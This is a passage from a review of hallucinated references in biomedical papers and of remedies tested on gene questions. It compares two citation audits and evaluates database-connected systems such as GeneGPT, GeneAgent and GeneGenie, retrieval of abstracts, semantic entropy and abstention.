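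### A second count, by title

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for titles instead of identifiers. They examined 111 million references from a 10% random sample of recent PubMed Central papers and from three preprint servers, which host papers before peer review. One of the three is bioRxiv, the main server for biology, with 261,928 preprints.

They first searched for each title in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed items that were not academic works, and a second attempt at reading the titles left 1.54% unmatched. They searched Google Scholar for the rest.

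Some genuine references still had no match, because of formatting errors or because no index lists the work. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of unmatched references before LLMs came into wide use and treated any later excess as hallucination, without deciding which individual references were invented. For example, if 0.50% had no match before and 0.77% have none now, the estimated rate of invention is 0.27%. Genuine references with no match don't distort this estimate as long as their share stays constant. If authors began to cite more works that no index lists, the method would count the increase as invented references.

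The rate for August 2025 was 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.21% on bioRxiv. Here are the two studies' results for PubMed Central, with the first rate calculated from the audit's totals:

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.47 million | 374,807 |
| References checked | 97.1 million | 19.2 million |
| What they looked up first | The PMID | The title |
| Share of references invented | About 0.014% (early 2026) | 0.27% (August 2025) |

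The second rate is almost 20 times the first. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references for PubMed Central in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in just over three years.

Much of the gap probably comes from references without a PMID, which Topaz and colleagues left out. An invented paper has no PMID of its own, so a reference to it is likely to be in that group. For these references to explain the whole gap, about 1.1% of them would have to be invented, which is plausible. The strict filters could explain some of the rest. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) also contrasts the identifier-based design with the title-based one.

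The studies agree more closely on the pattern. Both found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024 and that most affected papers contain only a few invented references. The study by Topaz and colleagues is more reliable on whether a particular reference is invented, but the estimate by Zhao and colleagues is probably closer to the total.

Peer review removed few of these references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3% of the invented references remained. The rate was lowest in the top tenth of journals by impact and highest in the bottom tenth, with no clear trend in between.

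### Did language models write them?

An invented reference does not prove that a language model wrote it, but the timing suggests that LLMs played a part. The rate in the Lancet audit stayed at about 4 per 10,000 papers through 2023 and rose sharply only after LLMs had become widely available. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to the 100 to 200 days that a paper usually spends between submission and publication. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so that lag alone would put the rise in the middle of 2023. Their explanation therefore works only if many authors began using LLMs for references about a year after its release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise began when AI tools started to search the web and add citations automatically.

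Zhao and colleagues also compared subfields on arXiv, a preprint server mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science. Subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of LLM use had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44. The same was true of individual papers. These results support the link with LLMs, but they come from outside biology. The correlation could also arise because researchers in a hurry both use LLMs more and check references less.

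*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up by Topaz's group, cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from the end of 2025 show signs of LLM use. These signs are now too common to set a biomedical paper apart. The group tested 26 models directly because published papers can't show which model invented a reference or how often that model invents them.

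An alternative explanation is paper mills, businesses that mass-produce fake papers and sell them to researchers who need publications. Topaz and colleagues found possible signs of one in a surgical journal, where 11 papers published in 2025 shared the same two core authors. The papers had 15 invented references on subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria.

The two explanations overlap, since Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (*Fake publications in biomedical science*, 2025) report that paper mills use AI to produce papers at scale. A mill's invented reference may therefore also be a hallucination, but one submitted by a fraudster rather than a careless author. People can also invent references without AI. Hosseini and Resnik (*Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, 2026) think this is rare, because they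 know of no reported cases. The low rate in 2023 is consistent with that view, although few people had looked for such references before.

### Real papers that do not support the claim

Both studies count only references to papers that do not exist, so they exclude references to real papers that do not support the claim being made. Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased citations are the bigger problem and that nobody can yet detect them well.

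*OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked the citations of AI agents that answer biomedical research questions. Of the 4,863 identifiers they cited, only about 35 (0.7%) were invented. Many of those came from one model, GLM-5.1, which sometimes gave clinical trial numbers from memory. Two language models then judged whether the cited records supported the claims. One failed 15.9% of the citations and the other 10.6%. Even at the lower rate, citations failed this check about 15 times as often as they contained an invented identifier.

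If more authors use such agents, the number of invented references could fall while the number of unsupported claims stays the same or grows. An audit of references like the one in *The Lancet* would then show an improvement, even though the papers' claims might be no better supported.

### From papers into databases

Invented references have already entered Google Scholar, where Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that exist only in other papers' reference lists. This makes later checks harder. Zhao and colleagues accept a reference as genuine if several papers consistently cite a work with that title, so an invented reference will pass if enough authors copy it.

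Neither study examined gene or protein databases, so their figures can't show whether invented annotations have entered them. An invented reference is unlikely to lead directly to an invented annotation, because a curator who looks for the cited paper will not find it. A more likely route is a real paper that states a false gene function and cites an invented source for it. A curator who requires experimental evidence in the paper itself should reject that claim, but a program that collects statements from papers without human review might not. Extraction errors, such as matching a substrate to the wrong enzyme, could also introduce false information into a database from a sound paper.

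Researchers could begin to test this with the 2,810 papers from the Lancet audit. Gene Ontology annotations list the paper they are based on, so a program could find every annotation based on one of those papers. Curators could then check whether each paper contains the evidence for its annotations.

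## Trials of remedies: database access, self-checking and abstention

Databases hold many of the facts that language models get wrong, so an obvious remedy is to let the model look them up. Researchers have also put relevant papers in the prompt, encouraged models to abstain from answering, and had them check their drafts against databases. Database access has produced the largest measured gains, but only on questions that the connected database can answer.

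### How GeneGPT looks up an answer

*GeneGPT* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that lets a language model query NCBI's databases. It used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, without any further training. A fixed prompt showed Codex how to write a query, using an instruction, two descriptions of NCBI's services and four worked examples. The user's question was added at the end.

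One test question was "What is the function of the gene associated with SNP rs1241371358?", with a request to solve it step by step. GeneGPT handled it like this:

1. The software added the question to the fixed prompt and sent both to Codex.
2. Codex wrote a simpler question, asking which gene the SNP is associated with, and then a web request for record 1241371358 in NCBI's SNP database. It ended the request with an arrow, as in the worked examples.
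3. The arrow told the software to stop Codex, send the request to NCBI and paste the reply into the text.
4. Codex continued from the longer text and wrote the gene's symbol, LRRC23, which was in the reply.
5. Codex then asked for the function of LRRC23. NCBI's first reply had also contained the gene's record number, 10233, so Codex requested that record directly instead of searching for the symbol.
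6. The software pasted in the second reply, and Codex wrote its answer, "Predicted to be active in cytosol."

The facts came from NCBI, but Codex could still have made mistakes when writing the requests or the answer. Jin and colleagues marked this answer correct, but a biologist would learn little from it because it gives only where in the cell the protein is probably active, not what the protein does.

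The worked examples in GeneGPT's prompt mattered more than the descriptions of NCBI's services. With only a description, GeneGPT failed every task. With a single example, which showed how to find the official symbol for LMP10, it did about as well as with the full prompt on every task except DNA alignment. The best version, GeneGPT-slim, used two examples and no descriptions.

### The original score of 0.83

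GeneGPT-slim averaged 0.83 on nine tasks from the first version of GeneTuring, and one of the two GeneGPT versions had the best score on eight of them. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could search the web, averaged 0.44, and the January 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 0.12. Bing outscored GeneGPT only at naming the genes linked to a disease, probably because many web pages discuss those genes.

GeneGPT's lowest score, 0.44 for aligning human DNA, understates its performance. Jin and colleagues gave half a point for the right chromosome with the wrong position, and GeneTuring had not specified which version of the human genome to use. Their error counts imply that GeneGPT-slim named the right chromosome for 43 of the 50 sequences, or 86%. Shang and colleagues, who graded only the chromosome, found a similar 91% in 2025 for the version with the full prompt.

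These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI has retired the version of Codex that GeneGPT used.

### Web access and database access in 2025

Shang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without web access. It got 99% of the gene name conversions wrong without web access and 99% right with it. Its error rates for gene aliases and gene locations were also substantially lower with web access.

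Web access barely changed GPT-4o's results on SNPs, most of which appear on few web pages. SeqSnap, which connects GPT-4o to NCBI, correctly answered every question about SNP locations and SNP-linked genes. Without NCBI, which contains the answers, GPT-4o had failed almost completely. This fits the prediction from the theory of rare facts that access to a source helps only if the source contains the relevant record.

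SeqSnap was right on 92% of the human DNA alignments, 85% of the multi-species alignments and 100% of the requests for the DNA letters at a given position. Shang and colleagues reran GeneGPT on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the full prompt, it nearly matched SeqSnap on both alignment tasks but extracted only 35% of the requested sequences, compared with 70% for the slim version.

GeneGPT got none of the amino acid translations right, since Jin and colleagues had not designed its prompts for that task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for the best score without using tools. Part of the difference is that GeneGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model, but access to NCBI did not make up for the lack of a suitable tool or prompt.

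SeqSnap failed on gene name conversion, probably because of its design. It first sorts each question into a category, and its developers describe NCBI requests for aligning sequences, looking up SNPs and fetching DNA by position. They describe none for looking up a gene's name, so GPT-4o may have answered those questions from memory. To a user, SeqSnap would have looked like a system with database access whether or not it had queried NCBI.

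### Newer systems

In a study published in January 2026, Abedini and colleagues tried to reproduce GeneGPT with GPT-4o-mini. With GeneGPT's arrow-based design, GPT-4o-mini scored below the original GPT-3.5 Turbo results on seven of the nine tasks. The score for aligning human DNA dropped from 0.42 to 0.07. GPT-4o-mini often didn't write its requests in the format that the software expected, and the system got stuck in a loop. In a second design, which let the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, scores rose on seven of the nine tasks. A newer model can therefore do worse than an older one if the surrounding software doesn't suit it.

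GenomAgent, Abedini and colleagues' own system, divides the work among several LLM agents and queries NCBI, the human gene-naming committee's database and a genome database at the University of California, Santa Cruz. It averaged 0.93 on the nine tasks. The whole test cost $2.11 in model fees, compared with $10.06 for GeneGPT-slim. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of the design produced the gain, and they attribute some of the improvement in DNA alignment to a new way of awarding partial credit.

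*GeneGenie*, from August 2026, is a more recent trial, though the newest of its six models dates from 2025. In a fixed sequence, a model plans the queries, the software searches stored copies of three curated databases and runs tools such as NCBI searches and a local DNA alignment program, and the model writes an answer from the results. With this system, the models correctly answered between 952 and 1,158 of GeneTuring's 1,600 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 72.4%. Without it, the best model answered 253 correctly.

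Part of this gain comes from formatting. GeneGenie counts only exact matches, and its final prompt specifies how to write a chromosome position or a species name. The models without tools received only the question, so they were less likely to match the expected wording. But two language models also graded the answers from 0 to 10 for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and the average rose by more than four points, which formatting alone is unlikely to explain.

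*GeneGenie* includes a comparison with earlier systems, from which this table takes eight tasks.

| Task | GeneGPT-slim | GenomAgent | SeqSnap | GeneGenie (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene name conversion | 100% | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Gene alias | 84% | 96% | 26% | 67% |
| Gene location | 66% | 96% | 36% | 36% |
| SNP location | 98% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Human DNA alignment | 44% | 82% | 92% | 94% |
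| Protein-coding genes | 100% | 100% | 69% | 3% |
| Gene ontology | Not tested | Not tested | 12% | 61% |
| Amino acid translation | Not tested | Not tested | 11% | 99% |

The columns are not directly comparable because GeneGPT and GenomAgent answered 50 questions per task from the older version, SeqSnap and GeneGenie answered 100 from the newer one, and the scoring rules differ. Every system still has at least one weak task, and the weak tasks vary between systems.

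The 3% score on protein-coding genes is strange, because guessing yes or no at random would give about 50%. GeneGenie's developers blame ambiguous database entries and prompts that did not cover special cases. The older version of GeneTuring records the answers to these questions as "TRUE" and "NA", and Jin and colleagues had to convert "yes" and "no" to match. If GeneGenie's exact-match test omitted this conversion, marking correct answers wrong may also have lowered the score.

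### Wrong queries, wrong records and misread results

Jin and colleagues wrote a harder test, GeneHop, with 150 questions that each require several lookups, such as the question about rs1241371358. GeneGPT averaged 0.50 on it. They also sorted GeneGPT's errors by cause, and this table adds up their counts.

| Cause of the error | GeneTuring (450 questions) | GeneHop (150 questions) |
|---|---|---|
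| Wrong database, or no query | 15 | 4 |
| Right database, but a badly written query | 1 | 37 |
| Answer in the reply, but not extracted properly | 10 | 38 |
| No answer in NCBI's databases | 27 | 5 |
| Other, mostly a different position on the right chromosome | 48 | 1 |

On single lookups, GeneGPT rarely wrote a bad query. In one case, it submitted the record number as "rs397784008", but NCBI's system requires the number without "rs". On questions with several steps, bad queries and poorly extracted answers caused 75 of the 85 errors. Each extra step adds a chance of error, and an early mistake carries over into later steps. *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (2025) reports that accuracy fell considerably when small models used GeneGPT's method, because they built requests incorrectly or could not interpret the replies.

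A correct query can still lead to the wrong record. An NCBI search for LMP10 returns three entries: the human gene PSMB10, the mouse gene Psmb10 and an old human record that NCBI has replaced. The model has to pick the human gene. If it picked the mouse gene, it would give a real identifier for the wrong species, and checking that the identifier exists would not catch the error. *GeneGenie* also reports that NCBI searches can return wrong or ambiguous results when the query is not specific enough.

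A model can retrieve the right record and still misread it. GeneGenie sometimes repeated the alias from the user's question as the answer, although its search had found the official symbol. In a case from GeneHop, GeneGPT described SEPTIN11 only as a "filament-forming cytoskeletal GTPase" and left out the gene's roles in cell division and transport within the cell, which the reference answer includes.

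Better queries don't help when NCBI has no record, which was the case for all 17 of GeneGPT's errors on gene locations. For example, NCBI's gene database has no entry for AC093802.1. GenomAgent, which queries more databases, raised the score for gene locations from 66% to 96%, as one would expect if other databases hold the missing records.

For these reasons, *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* advises researchers to keep verifying a model's output even when the model has web search and other tools. Ang and colleagues add that users should check which version of a database or tool the system used.

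### GeneAgent: checking a draft against databases

GeneGPT looks up facts before it answers. GeneAgent, from researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), writes a draft first and then checks it. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, built it on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to describe what the genes in a list have in common. It works in six steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a name for the biological process that the genes share and a few paragraphs about their functions.
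2. The system turns the name into separate claims, for example that ERBB2, KRAS and four other genes are involved in a certain kind of signalling.
3. A checking agent takes the gene symbols from each claim and uses them to query curated databases. GeneAgent can reach 18 databases through four web services. The agent then labels the claim as supported, partially supported or refuted, and lists the evidence.
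4. GPT-4 keeps or changes the name, and revises the paragraphs to match.
5. The system turns the revised paragraphs into claims and checks those too, along with the new name.
6. GPT-4 writes the final version based on the second report.

The databases are essential to this design because a model that checks its draft from memory can make the same mistakes again.

### How much GeneAgent improves on GPT-4

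Wang and colleagues tested GeneAgent on 1,106 gene lists with known names: 1,000 from the Gene Ontology, 50 from a study of proteins in cancer and 56 from the MSigDB collection. To keep GeneAgent from looking up the answer, they blocked its access to the source of each list.

The researchers used a language model trained on biomedical text to score how close each proposed name was to the official one, with 1 as a perfect match.

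| Gene lists | GPT-4 | GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Cancer proteins | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| MSigDB | 0.722 | 0.736 |

GeneAgent's gain in similarity over GPT-4 alone is statistically significant but small, about 0.02 on average. The difference is clearer among the best answers, where GeneAgent produced 170 names with a similarity to the official term above 0.9, compared with 104 for GPT-4 alone. The other 85% of GeneAgent's names scored lower, though many of these were broader than the official term rather than wrong.

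Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 list several functions for each MSigDB list and counted how many matched a significant result from g:Profiler, an enrichment analysis program. The share that matched rose from 56% when GPT-4 had only the gene names to 81% when it also had GeneAgent's verification reports. This increase is less impressive than it looks, because g:Profiler is one of the four services that GeneAgent consults, and Wang and colleagues describe blocking it only for the Gene Ontology lists. The reports could therefore have contained the terms that counted as correct, and GPT-4 may only have had to copy them.

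Neither test measured how many false statements remained in the final text, which would matter most to a user worried about hallucination. The closest evidence comes from GeneAgent's own checks. Of about 15,900 claims, it labelled 84% as supported, 1% as partially supported and 8% as refuted, and it gave no clear verdict on most of the rest. The claims it did not support came from 794 gene lists, and it revised its output for 703 of those lists.

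### The expert audit and the press

Two experts reviewed GeneAgent's verdicts on 132 claims from ten of the cancer-protein lists and judged 122 (92%) correct. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly range from about 87% to 96%, and the uncertainty is somewhat greater because the claims came from only ten lists.

The experts compared each verdict with the evidence GeneAgent had retrieved, but did not independently check whether the claim was true. If GeneAgent accurately reported what it found in an unsuitable database, its verdict would count as correct even if the claim was false. Wang and colleagues found such errors among GeneAgent's worst answers. It had endorsed some wrong names after consulting an unsuitable database, and rejected some right ones because its databases were incomplete.

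A supported claim can also leave out most of the genes it is meant to describe. For a list of 49 mouse genes related to ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, GeneAgent proposed the name "Cytosolic ribosome". This covered only 13 of the genes and left out those for the separate ribosomes inside mitochondria.

NIH's press release describes GeneAgent as "mitigating" hallucinations and mentions that such systems are limited by the information they can use. Weslan Hansen of the news site MeriTalk, however, wrote that, according to NIH, GeneAgent "does not carry the risk of hallucinations", a claim that does not appear in the release. Hansen's article also gives the 92% figure, which implies that some of the checks were wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that GeneAgent may still propose names that differ substantially from the right one.

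### Adding abstracts to the prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation gives the model text to read, such as abstracts, instead of database records. Huang and colleagues tested this in SciHorizon-Gene by asking the same questions with and without PubMed abstracts. They supplied abstracts already linked to the gene, so the models did not have to find the right papers. The test therefore mainly measures how well models use relevant text.

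When models had the abstracts, the average precision of their lists of Gene Ontology terms stayed about the same, but recall and F1 fell and the rate of hallucinated terms rose. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models picked up prominent phrases from the abstracts instead of translating them into the ontology's standard terms.

Some of that increase may only reflect a change in wording, because SciHorizon-Gene also counts a correct phrase from an abstract as hallucinated if it doesn't convert to a GO number. The fall in recall is harder to dismiss, although it may partly have the same cause.

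The abstracts made summaries of gene function longer and more fluent, but the summaries' wording moved slightly further from NCBI's description. A measure of how closely the meanings matched hardly changed. As with SHOC2, the added details could lower the score even if they were true.

Retrieved text may suit some tasks better than others. *Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP* notes that a collection of papers may contain the answer to a question, but that adding retrieved text can worsen results when the task is to extract relationships from a given passage.

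### Retrieval for the Reactome database

Reactome is a curated database of biological pathways. In *Application of Large Language Models for Annotating Genes into Reactome Pathways*, Wu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval system to help its curators decide which pathways a gene belongs to. The system searches PubMed for abstracts about the gene, finds pathways that contain the gene's known or predicted partners, and compares the abstracts with the descriptions of those pathways. GPT-4o-mini then summarises the best matches and cites the papers. The researchers prompt it to use only the supplied text and not to speculate.

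Wu and colleagues tested the system on 545 genes that curators had added to Reactome between two releases, using the older release as the starting point. It produced summaries for 326 (60%). Many of the other genes had no suitable partners in a known pathway, so the system had nothing to summarise. Returning no summary is less harmful than inventing a pathway, but the curator still has to do all the work for that gene.

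The summaries resembled the curators' annotations for the same genes much more closely than they resembled annotations for randomly chosen genes. This shows that the summaries were generally about the right subject, but they could still contain false statements. Hamed and colleagues did not report a shuffled comparison of this kind for their pairs of terms.

Five curators then tried the system on 19 genes. They rated four results as good, seven as acceptable and eight as bad. The bad results had several causes:

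- For ERC1, GATC and HRK, the papers were about the gene's partners and not the gene itself.
- For BIK, the paper was irrelevant.
- For NBL1 and one other query, the system found nothing, although a manual search of PubMed turned up several useful papers.
- For CHD1, the summary focused on a partner, CHD4.
- For HABP2, the model did not recognise FSAP as another name for the same gene and described it as a separate molecule that interacts with HABP2.

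The HABP2 error is a misreading of a genuine paper that produced a false biological claim. Wu and colleagues plan to add synonym lists to the prompt. They have already added experimentally confirmed protein interactions and a second check of each abstract's relevance. They report that the matches improved but give no new curator ratings.

The curators spent 2 to 41 minutes on each gene for which they recorded the time. It is unclear how much time the system saves, because there is no figure for curating the same genes by hand.

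### Asking the same question several times

Some questions have no suitable database, so researchers have looked for signs of uncertainty in the model's own answers. One approach, repeated sampling, is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. A model will usually repeat a fact it has learned, but its answers will vary if it is guessing among many possibilities.

Differences in wording can hide agreement. "Chromosome 16", "chr16" and "It is on chromosome 16" are different strings of text with the same meaning. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

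H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a model answers ten times, and seven answers mean chromosome 16, two mean chromosome 8 and one means chromosome 3. Then

H = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.80.

H is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. A system could show the most common answer when H is below a chosen threshold and abstain when it is above. The threshold determines how many questions go unanswered.

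Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented semantic entropy in *Nature* in 2024 and included biomedical questions from the BioASQ collection in their tests. These questions, which experts can answer from papers, are quite different from requests for an Ensembl identifier.

Semantic entropy should work well at detecting made-up digits in an identifier, because the digits are likely to change from one answer to the next, but it will miss a mistake that a model makes every time. In the study by Groza and colleagues, GPT-4 made the same mistake with "Angelman's syndrome" every time, and nearly half of the invented package names that Spracklen and colleagues examined also recurred every time.

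The results of Groza and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of what repeated sampling could achieve. With a plain instruction, about 41 of every 100 labels from GPT-4 were correct and 59 were wrong. Keeping only those that appeared in all five runs would leave about 31 of the correct labels (76%) and 17 of the wrong ones (28%). Precision would rise to about

31 / (31 + 17) = 65%,

and recall would fall from 0.34 to about 0.26. More than a third of the remaining labels would still be wrong, at five times the cost.

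Researchers could run a similar test on gene questions without collecting new answers. Shang and colleagues have published all the repeated answers from their GeneTuring test, with the scores. These could be used to calculate how often three matching answers are right, and how many questions would go unanswered if the system required all three to match.

### Inviting the model to abstain

A simpler method is to tell the model that it may decline to answer. In the gene-list test by Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, this worked well for GPT-4 but much less well for the other four models. GPT-4 had low or no confidence in only 4% of the real lists, so few answers were lost.

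On lists from experiments, GPT-4 declined more than half of the time. The downside of abstaining is harder to judge for these lists because nobody knows the right answers.

Münch and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tested abstention with fixed answer options, so their results don't show how often a model would decline to answer an open question. A more direct test would ask a model the same gene questions with and without inviting it to abstain, and count the errors avoided and the correct answers lost.

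The results of such a test might look like this, with invented numbers for 100 questions:

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Invitation to abstain | 48 | 7 | 45 | 87% |

The invitation avoids 33 wrong answers but loses 12 right ones. It helps overall if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than 12/33, or 36%, of what a right answer is worth. For a biologist about to spend months on an experiment, avoiding a wrong gene would be worth far more than that. For one who is collecting ideas and will check them all, the longer list might be better. A test that gives no credit for abstaining would rank the second prompt lower, with 48 points to 60.

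Software can also abstain in place of the model. If a search for AC093802.1 returns no record, the program could report that result directly instead of letting the model generate an answer. This loses few correct answers when the model is unlikely to produce the fact correctly without a database, as with most identifiers. However, a badly written query can also return nothing, so the program should check the query's format and try another database before reporting that no record exists.
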